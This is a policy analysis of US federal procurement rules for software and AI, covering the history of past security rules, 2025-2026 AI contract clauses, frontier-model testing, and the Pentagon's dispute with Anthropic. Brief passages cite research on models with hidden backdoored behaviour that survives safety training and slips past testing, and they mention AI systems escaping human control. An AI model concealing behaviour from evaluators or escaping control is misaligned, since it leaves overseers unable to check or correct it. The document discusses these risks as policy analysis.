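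Few customers wanted the higher-rated systems. Digital Equipment canceled its system in 1990, during evaluation, because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. Commercial buyers had no use for classification labels, and even the military found them awkward. A Navy email experiment showed that a system strictly following the rules was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical model that was supposed to guarantee security.

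The top class also faced a technical limit. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), a history by Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, describes eliminating "covert channels" as infeasible in practice. These are indirect ways to leak a secret, such as one program signaling to another by varying its processor use.

The criteria also became outdated quickly. Schaefer, who helped write them, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were designed for standalone computers, just before offices began to connect theirs. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's retrospective for the 30th anniversary, calls the preset packages of features well thought out but says they fitted other kinds of system poorly.

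An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Around the same time, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and rated products turned out to be no better at resisting attack than unrated ones. In 2014, the center's US successor stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

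Lipner concludes that the harm probably outweighed the good, though he grants that the features C2 required are now common and that nobody knows whether vendors would have added them anyway. He is not neutral, since he reviewed the Orange Book before publication and had worked on Digital's canceled system. Still, the ratings fit his account of the market, because the same office offered one cheap class and several expensive ones for the same buyers, and vendors mostly chose the cheap one.

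### The form software makers signed

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and federal agencies installed it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which OMB (2022) summarized as requiring the government to buy only securely developed software. In February 2022, NIST published the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices that developers should follow.

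*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), or memo M-22-18, turned that guidance into a duty on agencies, which had to obtain a signed statement from the producer before using most new software. Producers could sign one standard form for every agency. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) postponed the first collection deadline two days before it arrived.

| Step | Original plan | What happened |
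|---|---|---|
| Standard form | January 2023 | Released March 2024 |
| Agencies collect forms for critical software | June 2023 | Postponed to June 2024 |
| Agencies collect forms for all covered software | September 2023 | Postponed to September 2024 |
| FAR rule on the form | No date set | Still not proposed in September 2025 |

The final version, GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), required a signature from the chief executive or an employee who could bind the company. Signers stated that their company protected the computers on which it built software, used multifactor authentication there, checked for vulnerabilities and ran a program for outsiders to report flaws. A company could attach a report from a FedRAMP-certified assessor instead of signing. The government estimated that completing the form took three hours and 20 minutes, excluding the time needed to carry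 out the practices.

Willfully lying on the form could be a crime, but its wording would have made a lie much harder to prove than a machine shop's false score of 110. Producers signed "to the best of my knowledge", promised a "good-faith effort" to secure their source code and tracked where components came from "to the greatest extent feasible".

The rule was also weak because it bound only agencies. No FAR clause required vendors to provide the form (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A week after the form came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened a website where vendors could upload it (CISA, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live*, 2024). But CISA had no official role in collecting or checking the forms.

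Biden tried to fix both problems on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. His Executive Order 14144 called for FAR language requiring vendors to send CISA their statements with supporting evidence. In June, President Trump deleted these enforcement provisions through his own order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), but he kept the development framework as guidance and directed NIST to update it.

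### The withdrawal in January 2026

On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded both memos. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) explained that the 2022 policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, that it had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and that it had ignored insecure hardware. Days earlier, OMB's cybersecurity branch director, Nick Polk, had promised to remove "very burdensome compliance requirements", MeriTalk reported.

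It is fair to call the forms "unproven", since nobody has published evidence that they made software safer, but the same is true of most of the rules that survived. Vought offered no figures on the burden. The second reason is weaker, because the 2022 memo already let agencies ask for more than the form, including an outside assessment of critical products. The lack of hardware coverage was a reason to add a hardware rule.

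Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a current software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) on request. For a cloud service, the list should cover the software that is running. In July 2026, CISA replaced the government's 2021 guidance on what such a list should contain (Smith 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*).

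Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the change to create more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government. If each agency writes its own policy, a vendor could face the duplicated reviews that FedRAMP was created to end.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to write a security framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, after a bill on the subject had failed in the Senate. The first version, published a year later, grouped security work under five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and listed outcomes under each, such as managing remote access. NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024. Each company decides which outcomes matter to it and how far to pursue them.

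Obama's order also asked the Defense Department and GSA whether security standards belonged in federal contracts. In January 2014, they recommended making basic requirements a condition of award where appropriate. The FAR Council adopted 15 basic safeguards in 2016 but did not require contractors to use the framework.

In May 2017, Trump's Executive Order 13800 told every agency head to use the framework and to report on the agency's risks within 90 days, but it put no duty on suppliers. Agencies already had to follow SP 800-53, so the order mainly changed how they organized and described their work.

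The framework's design partly explains why. A contracting officer can tell a supplier to meet 110 requirements, and an inspector can count the ones it missed. But the framework has no pass mark, so it would be hard to say when a supplier had violated it. Congress also wanted it to stay voluntary. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 gave NIST continuing responsibility for voluntary, industry-led standards and barred agencies from regulating companies using information they had given NIST for that work.

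Even so, many companies use the framework. Ohio offers companies that follow it a legal defense against some data-breach lawsuits. If Schoemaker is right that the framework became a de facto standard, it did so without a general purchasing mandate for suppliers.

### What the lasting rules had in common

| | FedRAMP | SP 800-171 clause | Orange Book and C2 | Software attestation | Cybersecurity Framework |
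|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | From 2022 | Only for reporting break-ins | No | No specific one | Yes, for a voluntary framework |
| Identifiable asset | Federal data in a cloud service | CUI | Mainly classified files | No, almost any software | No, a whole organization |
| Dedicated office | Yes | Inspectors from about 2019 | Yes | Website only | NIST, with no power to enforce |
| Suppliers dependent on the buyer | Some | Many | Few | Few | Most users are not suppliers |
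| Suppliers had already paid | Yes, often heavily | Some | A few, for the high classes | Little beyond the form | Many, by choice |
| Result | Binding on agencies, required in practice for sellers | Binding, with outside checks suspended | Replaced | Withdrawn | Voluntary for most companies |

The clearest difference is how much the suppliers needed the government's business. Lipner attributes the Orange Book's failure mainly to the government being too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. A shop that makes valves for the Navy has less choice about complying. But dependence matters less when compliance is cheap, since vendors who skipped the Orange Book's highest rating, A1, did pay for the less demanding C2.

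Suppliers who have paid to comply with a rule have a reason to defend it, because it keeps out competitors who have not. A cloud provider that spent $3 million on FedRAMP would lose an advantage if the program ended, while a software company lost little when OMB made a three-hour form optional. Past spending gives a rule only limited protection, though. Assessors and some certified contractors objected when the Pentagon suspended CMMC's third-party stage, but only about 2,000 of an expected 76,000 companies had certificates.

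FedRAMP ran for 11 years on a memo, without a statute. But the Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda*, published in September 2025, suggests that statutes help. It lists nine government-wide purchasing rules. The three already in force all carried out acts of Congress, including a ban on buying Huawei equipment. Four others, including the software attestation rule, carried out executive orders, and none of them was in force. The FAR Council had withdrawn one of the four, on greenhouse gas disclosure, in January 2025 because the Biden administration was running out of time. The list is biased because rules drop off it once the Council finishes them. It therefore omits the 15 basic safeguards, which no act of Congress specifically ordered.

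The change of president cannot fully explain why the attestation rule was withdrawn. Biden's administration created the rule and Trump's withdrew it, but FedRAMP and the defense clause have each survived three changes of president.

Five cases are too few to say how much each factor matters. The factors also tend to occur together, because a rule with a working office behind it will, over time, produce suppliers who have paid to comply. Anyone filling in the table knows how each case ended, so they may be inclined to see dependence where a rule lasted. These cases are also among the best documented, while rules that an agency considered and quietly abandoned leave fewer records. The true share of rules that last is therefore probably lower than the two in five found here.

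The Orange Book did not last, even though it had a clear asset to protect and a dedicated office, so those two conditions are not enough to make a rule last.

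## What do federal purchasing rules already require of AI developers?

The purchasing rules that bind AI developers in December 2026 mostly protect the government's data or guard against political bias. The programs that test frontier models for dangerous abilities are voluntary.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who owes the duty | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nobody | All kinds of AI risk |
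| OMB memo on using AI (M-25-21) | In force | Agencies | Permitted use |
| OMB memo on buying AI (M-25-22) | In force | Agencies, through their contracts | Protection of data |
| "Unbiased AI" order and OMB memo (M-26-04) | In force | Agencies, through their contracts | Political neutrality |
| Energy Department AI clause | In force | Suppliers and their subcontractors | Political neutrality |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In force as a deviation; formal rule still to come | Suppliers | Protection of data, with terms on accuracy and safety |
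| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act | In force as an instruction to the Defense Department | The department, and suppliers once a clause exists | Protection of AI systems from theft and tampering |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Developers that signed | Catastrophic risk |
| June 2026 order on frontier models | Voluntary for developers | Agencies | Catastrophic risk, limited to hacking |
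| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | In force | Defense and intelligence agencies | Supplier conduct, probably including limits on use |
| Order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by a court as of June 2026 | Agencies | Permitted use |

### The framework that stayed voluntary

A law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to write a risk framework for AI, which NIST published two years later. The AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it might list the people its system could harm, choose ways to measure those harms and decide who is responsible for reducing them. A 2024 companion document for generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI framework has no pass mark.

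Several people, including Schoemaker, expected purchasing rules to make this framework binding. In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have required agencies to use it and procurement officials to draft contract language for AI suppliers. SP 800-171 had become binding in a similar way. The bill died when that Congress ended.

The Trump administration then moved away from the framework, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a legal defense if they follow the framework's generative AI companion, much as Ohio law does for companies that follow the Cybersecurity Framework. No federal contract clause generally requires vendors to follow either AI document.

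### OMB's two memos of April 2025

OMB issued two memos on April 3, 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. They replaced Biden administration memos and rest partly on statutes that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022, so a future president could rewrite them more easily than end such guidance altogether.

The memo M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety, such as a decision on benefits. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it and give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't meet these conditions, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo places no requirements on the developer, although an agency may need the developer's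 test results to comply.

M-25-22, the memo on buying AI, affects developers through agency contracts and has applied to new solicitations since fall 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against depending on one vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere, and they should favor American AI. The memo exempts national security systems and ordinary products in which AI is a minor feature. It doesn't require agencies to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

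### The "unbiased AI" terms

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", was the first presidential order to set conditions on how the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy should answer questions. LLMs are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The order's two principles are truth-seeking, which means accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

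OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, turned the principles into instructions and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their buying policies. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, basic documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For some purchases they may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. The memo discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and among its developer's most valuable assets.

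In its acquisition letter, the Energy Department declares compliance "material" to award and payment, instructs contracting officers to put an AI clause in applicable solicitations and contracts, and warns that noncompliance may lead to termination, according to Tillipman. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

The word "material" matters because of the False Claims Act. A security case under the Act usually depends on a fact an engineer can check, such as whether a server had multifactor authentication. Whether a model is neutral on immigration policy is much more debatable, and a vendor that loses such a case may face triple damages. Vendors can reduce this risk by promising only what they can document.

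### GSA's clause: three versions in seven months

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies across the government use to order goods and services. A term in these contracts therefore applies to purchases by many agencies besides GSA. On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed adding an AI term to them, numbered 552.239-7001.

The first version of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in any solicitation or contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), contractors would have had to disclose the AI systems they used in performing the work, and GSA could have added the clause to existing schedule contracts as well as new ones. GSA had planned to include the clause in the schedule's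 next update. Within three weeks it postponed that and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

In June, GSA issued a second, narrower version of its proposed clause that concentrated on government data inside LLMs. It asked for comments before deciding whether to use a deviation, a formal rule or both. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that a contractor would have had to pass the terms to the developers, operators, integrators and service providers behind its product, even those with no part in the main contract. The government could also have run bias tests without notice, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

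The revised GSA AI clause drew more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Nvidia argued that the duties should apply to whoever handles the government's data, not to whoever developed the model.

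GSA accepted much of this and issued the final text as a class deviation on September 28, effective October 19. Will (2026) describes the main changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors covered | Defined by their role, including the model's developer | Only those that handle government data |
| Vetting them | "Due diligence" over developers, operators and others | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
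| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedded partisan judgments | Mostly gone; "reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Charged to the contractor | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA copied the new accuracy term almost word for word from the truth-seeking principle in the 2025 order, but replaced "shall" with "reasonable efforts". A vendor accused of breaking this term can now defend itself by showing that it made such efforts, even if the model gave inaccurate answers.

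### What the GSA clause demands now

The General Services Administration's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses AI only on its own systems. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that a contractor must tell the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours and show its compliance through subcontract terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its vetting. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through agreements, so a developer's own limits on how customers use its model would not apply where they conflict with the clause.

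GSA also defined a category of records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, a developer that sees an agency suddenly asking hundreds of questions about one foreign port could learn something secret without reading any classified documents. Will notes that the definition resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July.

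Two provisions are closely related to AI safety. The government may run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness. The contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers more biased or less accurate.

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order with a software firm for a code-review assistant built on a frontier developer's model. The developer then updates the model, and the new version helps users write working attack code, which the old version refused to do. The software firm has a week to report the change. If the agency ends the order for cause, the firm owes at most $500,000 toward removing the assistant. But the clause sets no minimum level of safety, so the agency has to decide how much weakening of the model's safeguards to accept. If the original version had helped with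 attack code just as readily, the firm would have had no change to report.

The final rule on subcontractors may also exempt some frontier developers from the clause, because it covers only companies that process, transmit or handle government data. If the main contractor runs the model on a cloud that the developer can't see into, the developer may fall outside the definition, although the contractor is still responsible for the model. That follows Nvidia's principle, but it means the company best able to change the guardrails might have no duty under the clause.

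A main contractor need not pass down the rules on foreign ownership and control for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose code, data and weights are all public. Most models that people call open do not qualify, because only their weights are public.

GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on November 6. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts, as an April version of GSA's deviation memo had also provided (GSA, 2026). GSA has promised a formal rulemaking but set no date, and until then it can withdraw the clause as quickly as it issued it. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

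The clause does not bind every agency. In late October, industry groups and lawyers were still urging the FAR Council to set government-wide standards, and the FAR had no rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### Section 1513 and the link to CMMC

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, corrupted training data and the theft of AI components, including model weights. The strictest protection is for the most capable systems, which foreign governments are most likely to try to steal.

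The section directs the department to build the framework as an extension of its current cybersecurity programs, such as CMMC, and to amend the DFARS, or take similar action, so that AI contractors must follow it. Of the current AI rules, this one most closely repeats the history of SP 800-171, with a security standard, a contract clause and possibly a certificate.

The department had to send Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026. Less than a month after that deadline, it suspended CMMC's third-party stage, so any AI requirements built on CMMC would now depend on a program whose checks are under review. Section 1513 also covers the model's security but not its behavior, so a developer could protect its weights and still sell a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks.

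### CAISI's testing agreements

The government has tested frontier models mainly under voluntary agreements. CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that let government staff evaluate models before and after release. Tillipman reports that on May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. The department had also renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

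These agreements address catastrophic risk more directly than any purchasing rule, because CAISI focuses on AI abilities that threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a developer could bid for federal work without signing one, and would break no rule by releasing a model that did badly in CAISI's evaluations.

In March 2026, however, CAISI agreed to support the evaluation needs of USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out and adopt AI models. CAISI's findings could therefore influence which models agencies choose, even without a rule requiring it. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. Without published assessments, outsiders would have trouble tracing that influence.

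### The June 2026 order on frontier models

That order was Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. President Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft in front of technology executives but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others. Critics said the draft would slow American companies in competition with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

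The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST consults on the design of the process but doesn't make the decision.

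The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can then help choose those partners, which are meant to include organizations that protect critical infrastructure, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

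The order covers one catastrophic risk, hacking, but not others such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so the period may never begin for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the section as authority for a license, but it doesn't mention contracts, so an agency could still use its existing purchasing powers to give participating bidders a scoring advantage. Section 5(c) also denies anyone a right to sue under the order, so a company that disagreed with a designation would need another legal ground to challenge it.

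Tillipman regards the NSA's designation as a risk label rather than a seal of approval, because it marks a model as dangerous enough to need special handling. She expects participation itself to become the credential, because agencies want to be able to show that someone competent examined the models they bought. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. Both had reasons besides purchasing to cooperate, since they could hope to influence the details and a working voluntary system is a good argument against a compulsory one.

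### What came out after the August deadline

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the AI framework but did not publish it. An official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not reveal what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

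*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" that week, while large technology companies offered their own ideas for keeping federal contracts going. Purchasing was evidently already under discussion, even though the order's section on frontier models doesn't mention it.

By September, groups on both the left and the right wanted the White House framework for testing AI models published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview that the biggest companies received. Small developers can't prepare for a standard that only their larger rivals have read. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,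 and on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. Tillipman accepts keeping the test questions secret, but not the standard itself. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, and that the NSA supply the classified details in a confidential annex. FedRAMP and SP 800-171 both grew from documents that any supplier could download. If this framework's standard stays secret, an agency could ask for proof that a developer took part, but most buyers and bidders would not know what the proof meant.

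The administration has also been working through a nonbinding accord with frontier labs. On December 3, the chairs of its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted the news site Semafor. One deadline gives the labs until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A lab that misses it breaks no law or contract, but a buying agency could later ask to see an auditor's report.

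### The national security memorandum

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued within days of the June order, has harsher consequences. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor.

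The duty falls on the agencies, but the effect on suppliers could be severe. A main contractor that builds a product on one developer's model now has to consider whether it might lose the contract because of that developer. The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so one likely target is a developer that restricts how the military uses its models. If so, this part of the memorandum mainly protects the government's freedom to use what it buys. Refusing to allow some uses on safety grounds could count against a developer.

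### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both purchasing rules and direct regulation. Under the bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, a federal council would list AI systems made by companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use those systems without an exception. The bill addresses where a model comes from and who might see the data, and it would set no safety requirements for American developers.

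The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would regulate developers of the most advanced AI systems directly, whether or not they sell to the government. They would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying those systems or face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Both expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

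## How much pressure can federal purchasing put on frontier AI developers?

If Lipner is right that the government was too small a customer for the Orange Book to succeed, purchasing rules should put little pressure on most frontier AI developers, because federal sales are a tiny part of their revenue. The Defense Department tested this prediction in 2026 when it tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give up two of its safety limits.

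### What share of sales comes from the government?

Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, reported that the US government accounted for 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024. A company that depends this heavily on government sales can argue over a contract term but can't give up the customer.

In summer 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each allowing it to spend up to $200 million. It committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement. The table is based on the generous assumption that each developer gets the full $200 million in a single year.

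| Company | US government money in a year | Company revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | About $52 billion | $71 billion (2024) | 73% |
| Anthropic | At most $200 million | Over $30 billion (spring 2026) | Under 0.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | At most $400 million | About $100 billion (July 2026) | 0.4% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | At most $200 million | About $400 billion (2025) | 0.05% |

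Anthropic's revenue figure comes from Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*, and the combined figure comes from Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Both are annualized, meaning they project recent sales over a full year. Lockheed's share is about 180 times that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The table leaves out other federal sales, so the true shares are somewhat higher. In March 2026, Anthropic's executives told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue tied to Defense Department work alone was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $900 million would be only 3 percent of $30 billion.

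xAI depended on the government more. Bloomberg reported that it took in $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about $430 million a year, so a full $200 million would have been nearly half its revenue. SpaceX, which launches satellites for the military and NASA, bought xAI in February 2026, and the combined company probably has more to lose from a quarrel with the government than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

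In August and September 2025, the developers also offered their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing: OpenAI and Anthropic for $1, Google for 47 cents per agency and xAI for 42 cents. The companies couldn't make money at these prices, so they must have wanted something else, such as full-price sales later or good relations with officials. The government may therefore have more influence over them than its share of their revenue alone would give it.

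### The terms in dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used a separate version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than commercial customers get. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's usage policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked the model.

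In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing.

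Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that no vendor should have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on getting an exception that way.

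Under either argument, the department still had an obvious solution, which was to buy from someone else. The later lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a supplier that refused its terms.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

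Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

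OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It said the agreement respected limits on domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

Agencies obeyed the president's post without waiting for a regulation. GSA removed Claude from USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, four days after he announced it. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

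Anthropic had already earned the main security credentials the government offers. It had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had a FedRAMP High authorization. These credentials can help a company win business, but they did not protect Anthropic once the buyer objected to its terms.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws, which go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

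| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the ban and the designation | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What came next | Government's appeal of the March order still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

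Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She found no evidence of a real risk of sabotage. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic showed that it can't change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she stressed that the department remained free to choose its AI vendor.

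The appeals court was more deferential. When it refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

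Katsas's strongest point at that hearing was that the department would soon need a newer model, so it made little difference that Anthropic could not alter the installed one. The department and its cloud providers do test each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests would not be enough. But tests can miss behavior that a developer hides on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, demonstrated this with models trained to have harmful hidden behavior that survived standard safety training. Katsas's argument is weak because the same is true of any developer's model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on trust.

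For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work, while civilian agencies may buy it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full appeals court will rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. If the current ruling stands, the Pentagon will gain bargaining power over every AI supplier. Anthropic told the court that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

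### A buyer can loosen safety limits too

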